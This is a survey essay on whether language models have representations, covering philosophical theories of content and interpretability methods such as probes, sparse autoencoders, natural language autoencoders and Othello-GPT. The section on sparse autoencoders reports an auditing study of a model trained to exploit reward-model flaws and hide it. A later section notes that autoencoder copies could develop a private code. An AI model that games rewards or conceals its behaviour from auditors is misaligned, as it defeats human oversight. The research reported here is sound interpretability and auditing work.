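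Cameron Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a state's content depends on how the system would detect and correct its own errors. Suppose a frog snaps at a bee, gets stung instead of fed, and then gets better at telling bees from flies. The correction shows that bees were never part of what the state represented, even though it used to respond to them. If the frog could never learn the difference, we would not have this reason to call its response to the bee a mistake. Because the theory counts only errors the system can in some way notice, an observer can't assign whatever content is convenient.

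### Swampman and the trained network

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Swampman, would walk and talk like the original but would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. If content depends on history, his internal states would at first be about nothing. Many people find this hard to accept, because he would appear to do things like ask for directions.

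Shea accepts this consequence for the moment when Swampman appears. As Landau and Keren describe his reply, Swampman's states can acquire content once he deals with his surroundings, gets feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. The relevant functions can therefore come from learning or design as well as evolution. On a forward-looking theory, Swampman is arguably better off, because he is already able to correct his mistakes when he steps out of the swamp.

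Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history, though it consists almost entirely of training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this history is enough for teleosemantics. Training keeps weights that lower the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism to reproduce. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes set a standard for what counts as working normally. That seems right. For a state to have a function, it must be there because of something it did, and a directed process can meet this condition as well as a random one.

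Some states in a trained network may have no function because they are by-products that never lowered the loss. To identify the function of a state that did lower the loss, we need to know what the state did. For example, a state that helped the network predict plural verbs presumably has the function of tracking plural subjects. Whether training on text can also give states the function of tracking things outside the text is a separate dispute.

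In a machine version of Swampman, a faulty disk produces, by chance, a file with the same numbers as the weights of a trained model. The two networks would assign the same probabilities to every text, and every experiment on their activations would have the same result. If history fixes content, only the trained network's activations are about anything. So on a historical theory, experiments on a finished network can't establish content unless researchers also know how the network came about. For real models they usually do, at least in outline.

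The forward-looking theory has a different difficulty with language models. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model that makes a mistake in one conversation does not learn from it in later ones. It can correct itself within a conversation if later text reveals the mistake. Anyone applying Buckner's theory has to decide whether this is enough or whether correction must leave a lasting change in the system.

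### Stricter and more relaxed views

Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers about the word "representation". They concluded that it probably doesn't refer to anything real, and that loose usage is welcome because it helps the fields compare their work. In *Where did real representations go*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer calls this "a sad fate" for the concept. He wants to reserve the word for states that a thinker can use when detached from the stimulus, as when someone at home plans a walk through a distant city. A frog's fly detector works only while something moves in front of the frog, so it would not qualify even if it never made a mistake.

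Whether a language model meets Krakauer's condition depends on what we count as the stimulus. If a user asks for the quickest way from the Louvre to the Eiffel Tower, neither building is in front of the model, so in one sense all its states about Paris are detached. But those states are direct responses to the text. Under a strict reading, the model would have to do something comparable to planning, such as trying out several routes internally before writing any down.

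Frances Egan's account is less strict, since it treats content as an explanatory gloss. In her view, the core of a theory of vision or reasoning is the mathematical function the system computes. Researchers add content to explain how computing this function helps the system in its surroundings. Early vision, for example, computes how sharply light intensity changes from point to point on the retina. We describe it as representing edges because the sharp changes around us mostly come from the edges of objects. If they mostly came from shadows, we would describe the same computation differently.

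The disjunction problem is much less pressing on this view, because we can choose between "fly" and "fly or bee" according to what we want to explain. The drawback is that a network's mistakes count as mistakes only relative to somebody's explanatory purposes. Many engineers could probably accept that, but it is less attractive to anyone who wants to know whether a model has beliefs of its own, since a belief is supposed to be true or false regardless of why we are interested in it.

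### Harding's conditions for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical notion into conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets all three:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
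3. Misrepresentation: it is possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers can test whether the activations carry this information by trying to read it from them with a probe. They can test whether the model uses the information with an intervention, which changes the activations to see if the verb changes too. To look for misrepresentation, Millière and Buckner suggest starting from a mistake, such as the model writing "are" after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" from the activations, and changing them to "singular" makes the model write "is", then the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

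*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a much simpler network, which compares two pairs of items. Part of the network carries information about whether the items in one pair are the same, and the rest uses this information to compute the answer. For one input, that part takes the value for "same" although the items differ, and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the items as the same, and this helps explain the wrong answer.

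Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that information and use help to determine content. He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, where use does better but often leaves several contents possible. He thinks misrepresentation is a test of whether a theory of content is adequate, not something that determines content. This seems correct, because the activations can misrepresent plural subjects only if something else already makes them about plural subjects.

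*Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the third condition, but for a different reason. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so the possibility of misrepresentation need not be among the signs that something is a representation. Harding's condition is still useful in experiments. If researchers claim that a state represents grammatical number, they should be able to predict which verb errors will coincide with a wrong value of that state. Without such predictions, their claim is hard to distinguish from the claim that the state correlates with grammatical number.

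### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that the representations in networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and texts are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks are recovering the reality that produces them.

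The vectors of two networks can't be compared entry by entry, because the networks may use different numbers of entries and arrange them differently. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For a network that turns input x into the vector f(x), the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors:

K(i, j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j)

The table of all these similarities is called the kernel, and kernel alignment measures how alike two kernels are. To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the k pictures that the image model treats as most similar to it, and for its caption the k captions that the language model treats as most similar. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

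alignment = average over i of (number of shared neighbours of i) / k

If k is 10 and the lists for a picture of a lighthouse share two members, the picture scores 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also aligned better with image models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score reflects noise or major differences.

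"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues, from similarities between different networks' representations, that the networks are approaching a common endpoint that reflects the world that produced the data. It suggests that they converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because bigger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions.

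They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of separate events. Their learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. It does best when the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, a measure of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = ln [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If a and b each make up 1 per cent of observations and the combination makes up 0.1 per cent of pairs, they occur together ten times as often as expected, and K is about 2.3. Suppose each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Two pictures then occur together with the same probability as the events they show, and the same is true of two descriptions, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions end up with the same kernel.

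Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and texts don't match up like this. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. They also mention another cause of convergence, which is that AI researchers share preferences and hardware and so tend to build similar systems.

### Correcting for chance similarity

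In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the alignment would appear between unrelated networks. Model size can inflate measures that compare whole kernels, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is roughly a correlation between the two tables of similarities. With n inputs and vectors of d entries, the CKA of unrelated representations grows roughly with d/n, so large models look more alike simply because their vectors are longer. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on model size. For k neighbours it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs.

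Another problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took as their threshold a score that chance reaches only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is zero below the threshold, and above it is

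corrected score = (score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

With a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The representations of better models therefore match more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but the researchers found no such match in the exact distances. They call the weaker claim, about neighbours alone, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

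Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million but still compared only the 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, an image model might match a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew along with the collection. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each differently.

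Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a real trend, because the chance level for the best-matching layers differs between models. For Meta's first LLaMA models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the language models, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They also attribute the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to the test itself, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the comparison finer. Whether whole kernels converge remains open, but the evidence for some shared structure is fairly strong.

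### Why alignment does not fix content

Suppose two networks had identical kernels, the best result Huh and colleagues could hope for. We would know that the networks treat the same inputs as similar, but not what their states are about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what "Platonic object" the networks are supposed to be approaching. The proof for the idealised world doesn't identify it either. Huh and colleagues remark that its "events" can be states of the world or just labels that index observations, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

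Landau and Keren connect this with the disjunction problem. Suppose that in a collection of photographs, every cow stands on grass and nothing else does. If one network responds to the cows and another to the grass, their kernels could match perfectly, because both networks group the same photographs together. Landau and Keren take the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical illustration of this worry, but the two problems are different. Shuffling the captions removes similarity due to chance, whereas the cow network and the grass network match because cows and grass always appear together in the photographs.

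A more varied collection would help, since a photograph of a cow on a beach would separate the two networks. But other properties would still occur together, and the kernel would not show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show how a network uses its vectors. Two networks might encode the same similarities when only one uses them to produce its answers. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what particular states contribute to a network's success or failure at particular tasks.

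## How representations are found and tested

Subject-verb agreement, as in "the boy goes" and "the boys go", offers a simple case for testing Harding's three conditions: information, use and misrepresentation.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT, a model Google released in 2018, contains information about grammatical number and whether it uses that information. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas the models described so far read only from left to right. Lasri and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, blanked out the verb and compared the probabilities BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT is right if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "go", because the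 nearest noun is "keys".

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property from activations. A linear probe for number computes

P(singular | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · r + b)))

Here r is the activation at one word in one layer, a list of 768 numbers in BERT. The probe has 768 weights, θ, and a constant b. It multiplies r by θ entry by entry, adds up the products and adds b. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the word is singular, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts θ and b using words labeled singular or plural, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and the probe measures how far r lies along it.

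At every layer of BERT, linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. When a verb was masked, the probes could not detect its number at first, because the same mask token replaces singular and plural verbs. The information at that position increased over the first seven layers until it was nearly complete, so BERT must have brought it in from other words.

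A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If it is flexible enough, it might memorise which words are plural, using the activations only to identify the word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the language model's training could have led it to encode them, so the probe can do well only by memorising. The useful figure is the difference:

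selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 97 per cent on number and 60 per cent on the control task, while a larger probe scores 98 and 95. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 3 points, compared with 37 for the linear probe. Its result is therefore much weaker evidence about the model.

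Even a selective probe shows only that a model's representations contain the information. The probe may have found what Lasri and colleagues call a "spurious encoding", which researchers can read but the model does not use.

### Erasing grammatical number

To test for use, Lasri and colleagues removed the information and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb. Removing part of an activation is called ablation. Their version subtracts whatever lies along the probe's direction:

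r′ = r − ((θ · r) / (θ · θ)) θ

After this step θ · r′ is zero, so the probe can no longer predict number from r′. Other directions may still encode number, so the researchers trained a new probe on what remained, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict number. For nouns, this required erasing between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer.

They did this at the subject and, separately, at the blank. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy on the verb fell in each case.

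| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Erasing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point in any of these layers, so general damage to the activations does not explain the losses. BERT relied on the erased information, first at the subject and later at the blank.

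At layer 8, erasing number at either place did little harm, so by then most of the information must have been at other words or in several places at once. In a further experiment, accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the researchers stopped the blank from attending directly to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the subject. Much of the information therefore reached the blank through other words in the sentence.

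The study also found a clear case where a probe's accuracy was misleading about how BERT chooses verbs. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together identified the grammatical number of both almost perfectly. But erasing the directions it found had little effect on BERT's choice of verb at the blank, because BERT relied on different directions there.

### Correcting an error

The test for misrepresentation starts from a wrong verb, as Millière and Buckner suggest. If the probe reads a singular subject as plural, with θ · r + b = −2, researchers can shift the activation until the probe reads "singular" with equal confidence:

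r′ = r + (4 / (θ · θ)) θ

This raises the total from −2 to 2, and should correct the verb if the wrong value caused the error. Lasri and colleagues did not take this step, but Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had tried something similar in 2018 with an older kind of network that processes one word at a time. They used a probe to adjust the network's activations during processing, after which the network chose the correct verb more often.

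A shift in a model's activations that corrects a verb might favour singular verbs everywhere, rather than change how the model represents that verb's subject. Researchers can test this with a sentence that has two subjects and two verbs. Correcting the representation of one subject should change its own verb and leave the other verb alone, while a shift of the same size in a random direction should change neither.

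Steering shifts an activation along a chosen direction. Patching, another common intervention, copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another, for example from a run on "the boys" into a run on "the boy". Either can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often and across many methods, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. The difference may be harmless if later layers ignore it. But an unusual activation can also trigger a pathway that the model never normally uses, and still produce the behaviour the researchers predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

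### Concepts as directions

Linear probes and steering treat a concept as a direction in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally encode concepts this way, and the distance along the direction gives the concept's strength. The arithmetic with "king" and "queen" is an early example. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists work that assumes linear encoding for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among other things.

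Some features of language models need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. In small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model demonstrably using a non-linear encoding for a variable in its computation. Other researchers interpret the evidence differently, and the disagreement matters for how flexible a method for finding and testing representations should be.

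If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 6,144 entries in its residual stream could hold only 6,144 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks hold more by letting directions overlap. A small example shows how. Suppose activations have just two entries, and a network has to keep track of three features:

cats = (1, 0)

taxes = (−0.5, 0.87)

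football = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. If a text is only about cats, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives readings of 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network treats negative readings as zero, only the cats reading remains. A text about both cats and taxes gives (0.5, 0.87), with readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the positive readings still identify the two features, though at half strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once, which is plausible for concepts, since most texts are unrelated to most topics.

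The first entry of the activation contributes to all three features, so looking at single entries would not reveal any of them. Overlap also complicates ablation. Erasing the cats direction from the activation for a text about taxes lowers the reading for taxes from 1 to 0.75, although the text never mentions cats.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property its designers thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without being told what to look for. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from the code. For a language model's activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, none of them negative, for a large collection of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

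ĥ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part penalises the use of many features, with a weight set by the constant λ. Some versions instead fix the number of features that can be active. In the example above, the activation (1, 0) can be rebuilt exactly from cats alone at strength 1, or from cats at 2 with taxes and football at 1 each. The first has a penalty of λ and the second 4λ, so training favours the first.

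The features have no names at this stage, so a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and suggests a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards good reconstruction, whether or not anyone can interpret the resulting directions. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts when the feature will be active. This test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely correlates with it.

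David Chanin and colleagues described another failure, called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. The label "begins with s" then looks right on most examples but fails on some for no obvious reason.

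Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a more practical test. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they include chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented academic paper. Other AI agents then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder helped the agents only if its training data included those documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a sparse autoencoder on general data and found no reliable benefit in any version of the task. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd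 behaviors. So the absence of a feature from a sparse autoencoder is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

Researchers use attribution graphs to study how a model gets from a question to an answer, which features at a single layer don't show. An attribution graph traces which features contributed to later features and to the output. To build one, researchers first train a transcoder, which replaces parts of the network and imitates their outputs using sparse features. In a 2025 example that Šekrst and Geld describe, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

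The graph on its own is a hypothesis about the substitute. The intervention tests that hypothesis on Claude, because Claude produces the answer. If the substitute had not matched Claude's computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach on poetry. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This suggests that the model selected the rhyme before it wrote the line, rather than when it reached the end.

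So the activations at the line break carried information about the coming rhyme, and the model used it to build the line. This also partly meets Krakauer's demand that a representation be detached from the stimulus, since "rabbit" was not yet in the text. Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, is harder to apply to plans than to states about the input, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. If a model plans to end on "rabbit" and then ends on another word, the plan has failed, but it was not false.

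### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the sparse code with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short passages describing it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, the loss is

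loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. To measure success, the researchers compare the loss with that of a trivial method that always guesses the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

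The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

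They then returned to the rhyme, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two vectors, and the difference between them gave a direction for steering:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

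They added a scaled version of Δ to Claude's activation at the line break. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They count about half of the attempts as successes. One good line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but others were garbled. When they instead patched in the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same patch worked on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

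The steering result is good evidence that Claude uses something at the line break to choose its rhyme, but weaker evidence that the explanation describes the plan accurately. Adding the idea of a mouse might make "mouse" more likely whatever the activation had contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with another experiment. When a system prompt told Claude that even numbers earned a reward and the user asked for an odd number, Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered Claude with the difference between the original and edited versions. Odd answers became more common, although the edit named no particular answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that Claude may have responded to the steering as it would to a new instruction. On their reading, the state affects the choice, but it could just as easily be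 a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers as a belief about rewards.

### Invented details in the explanations

The explanations often contain false statements. In the poetry example, they quoted lines that were not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, an explanation might name a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable. Deleting a true claim made reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

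Researchers can make these checks because they can compare claims about the text with the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects in this way. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test doesn't help either, since it rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, even if the explanation misdescribes what the activation does. If the verbaliser always wrote "Korean chronicle" for one kind of activation, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the right vector from those words even if they were false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as a sign that the whole explanation is faithful.

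Experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, support this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations revealed what the model had inferred about a text, such as the period of a book, or how it had solved a mathematics problem. Scores on both tests rose early in training and later fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations were losing information useful to a reader and gaining information useful for rebuilding the vector. They also added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the explanations considerably more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague.

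The method is still useful for suggesting hypotheses. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's author more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the explanations revealed information that the model could not readily report. In Anthropic's auditing task, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the audited model's behaviour without access to its training data.

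In one of Anthropic's cases, the model also seems to have misrepresented the user's language. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who had written in English. The explanations described such a user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The most direct test of misrepresentation would be to correct the model's representation of the user's language and see whether it replied in English, as with the singular subject and its verb.

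### Can a flexible method find anything?

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, a sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the right next word is "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named and outputs the other name. Researchers look for the part of the activation that holds this record and replace it with the same part from a sentence in which the first person is the giver. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now write "Kristi".

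The record need not sit in particular entries of the activation, so researchers train a mapping, usually linear, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap one part in those coordinates and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can take any reversible form, then under fairly weak assumptions one exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that each layer can lead to every possible output.

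This result is possible because a mapping can work like a lookup table if every input produces a distinct activation. The mapping identifies the inputs, computes the algorithm's answer, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer. It then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to match the algorithm for Juana and Kristi almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights. Such a match therefore does not show that a trained model uses the algorithm.

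One reply is to allow only linear mappings. For the largest Pythia model in the study, the success of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope from a test of what the model has learned. But this restriction helps only if networks encode the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view for this task but say they can't justify it formally. If that view is wrong, researchers have no principled way to balance accuracy against flexibility, much as with probes.

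*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but distinguishes implementation from explanation. A network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping gives the right control over the network, but the algorithm explains the network's success only if it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. Sutter and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this distinction, because their flexible mappings did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Other researchers, by contrast, have found that variables located with linear mappings help predict how models behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. The paper's reply seems the better one because it gives a reason to prefer some mappings to others without assuming linear encoding.

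Neither reply removes the problem completely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find features a model doesn't use. The researchers tried to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, so that "the man" would go with "is" and "the woman" with "are". Competent English speakers don't follow this rule, and neither does Pythia. Yet the researchers found a linear mapping that let them change the verb's number by swapping the supposed gender feature, even in sentences they had held out from training.

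A two-number example shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and suppose the network never uses g to choose the verb. Let n be 1 for a singular verb and −1 for a plural one. A linear mapping can rewrite the pair (g, n) as

u = g

v = g + n

For "the man", g is −1 and n is 1, so u is −1 and v is 0. If researchers change u to the woman's value, 1, and leave v at 0, converting back gives g = 1 and n = v − g = −1, which produces a plural verb. The researchers seem to have changed only gender, but because they held v, the sum of g and n, fixed, changing g also changed n.

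Sutter and colleagues distinguished the invented rule from real number agreement by mapping the model's behavior across the whole range of values. For real agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For the invented rule, the direction that separated men from women was at right angles to the direction that changed the verb.

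Erasing a feature provides a further check. In Llama 3.1, researchers used the same kind of mapping to find a feature that seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. This rule is far more plausible than the one about gender, and swapping the feature changed the answers as expected. But erasing it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas erasing grammatical number from BERT lowered accuracy by up to 33 points. The model hardly needed the supposed carry feature, although other parts of a network can sometimes make up for one that researchers remove.

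## Whether models contain world models

A world model is a connected structure of internal states that mirrors the relations in some domain, such as the layout of a city's streets, and that the system uses to succeed in that domain. This is more than keeping track of whether a subject is singular, which a model can do without any wider picture of what a text is about. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) quotes a similar definition from Yildirim and Paul: "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations". Researchers use the term for claims of quite different strength, at least three of which should be distinguished.

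- **A used map.** Some internal states mirror the domain, and the system's success depends on the match. The evidence would be a probe that reads the map, together with interventions on the map that change behaviour as the map predicts. This is the exploited correspondence that Shea requires.
- **A consistent map.** The parts of the map also fit together. However the system arrived at a situation, it expects the same things to be possible next, and it expects different things in different situations. Testing this takes many pairs of histories, including unusual ones.
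- **An offline map.** The system can run the map ahead of events and choose an action by where it leads. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain's place cells do this while the rat stays where it is. The evidence would be states about future situations that affect the present choice, ideally for more than one possible course of action.

A system could plan with a patchy map, so evidence of planning isn't evidence of consistency.

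There is also disagreement about what a world model should match. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the view of world models as mirrors of reality with the view of them as maps for action. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is, but it doesn't need to simulate every particle. On the action view, a good world model can leave out differences that don't matter to the task.

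### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the training data included no description of the board or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 112,000 championship games. The network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, compared with 5.17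 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more complex, non-linear probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

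To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment in the following layers because later computation otherwise restored some of the original information. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves and counted the mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per board with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

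This is strong evidence that the network has a map of the board and uses it. It also bears on Harding's condition of misrepresentation, since the network chose moves that were legal only on the false board.

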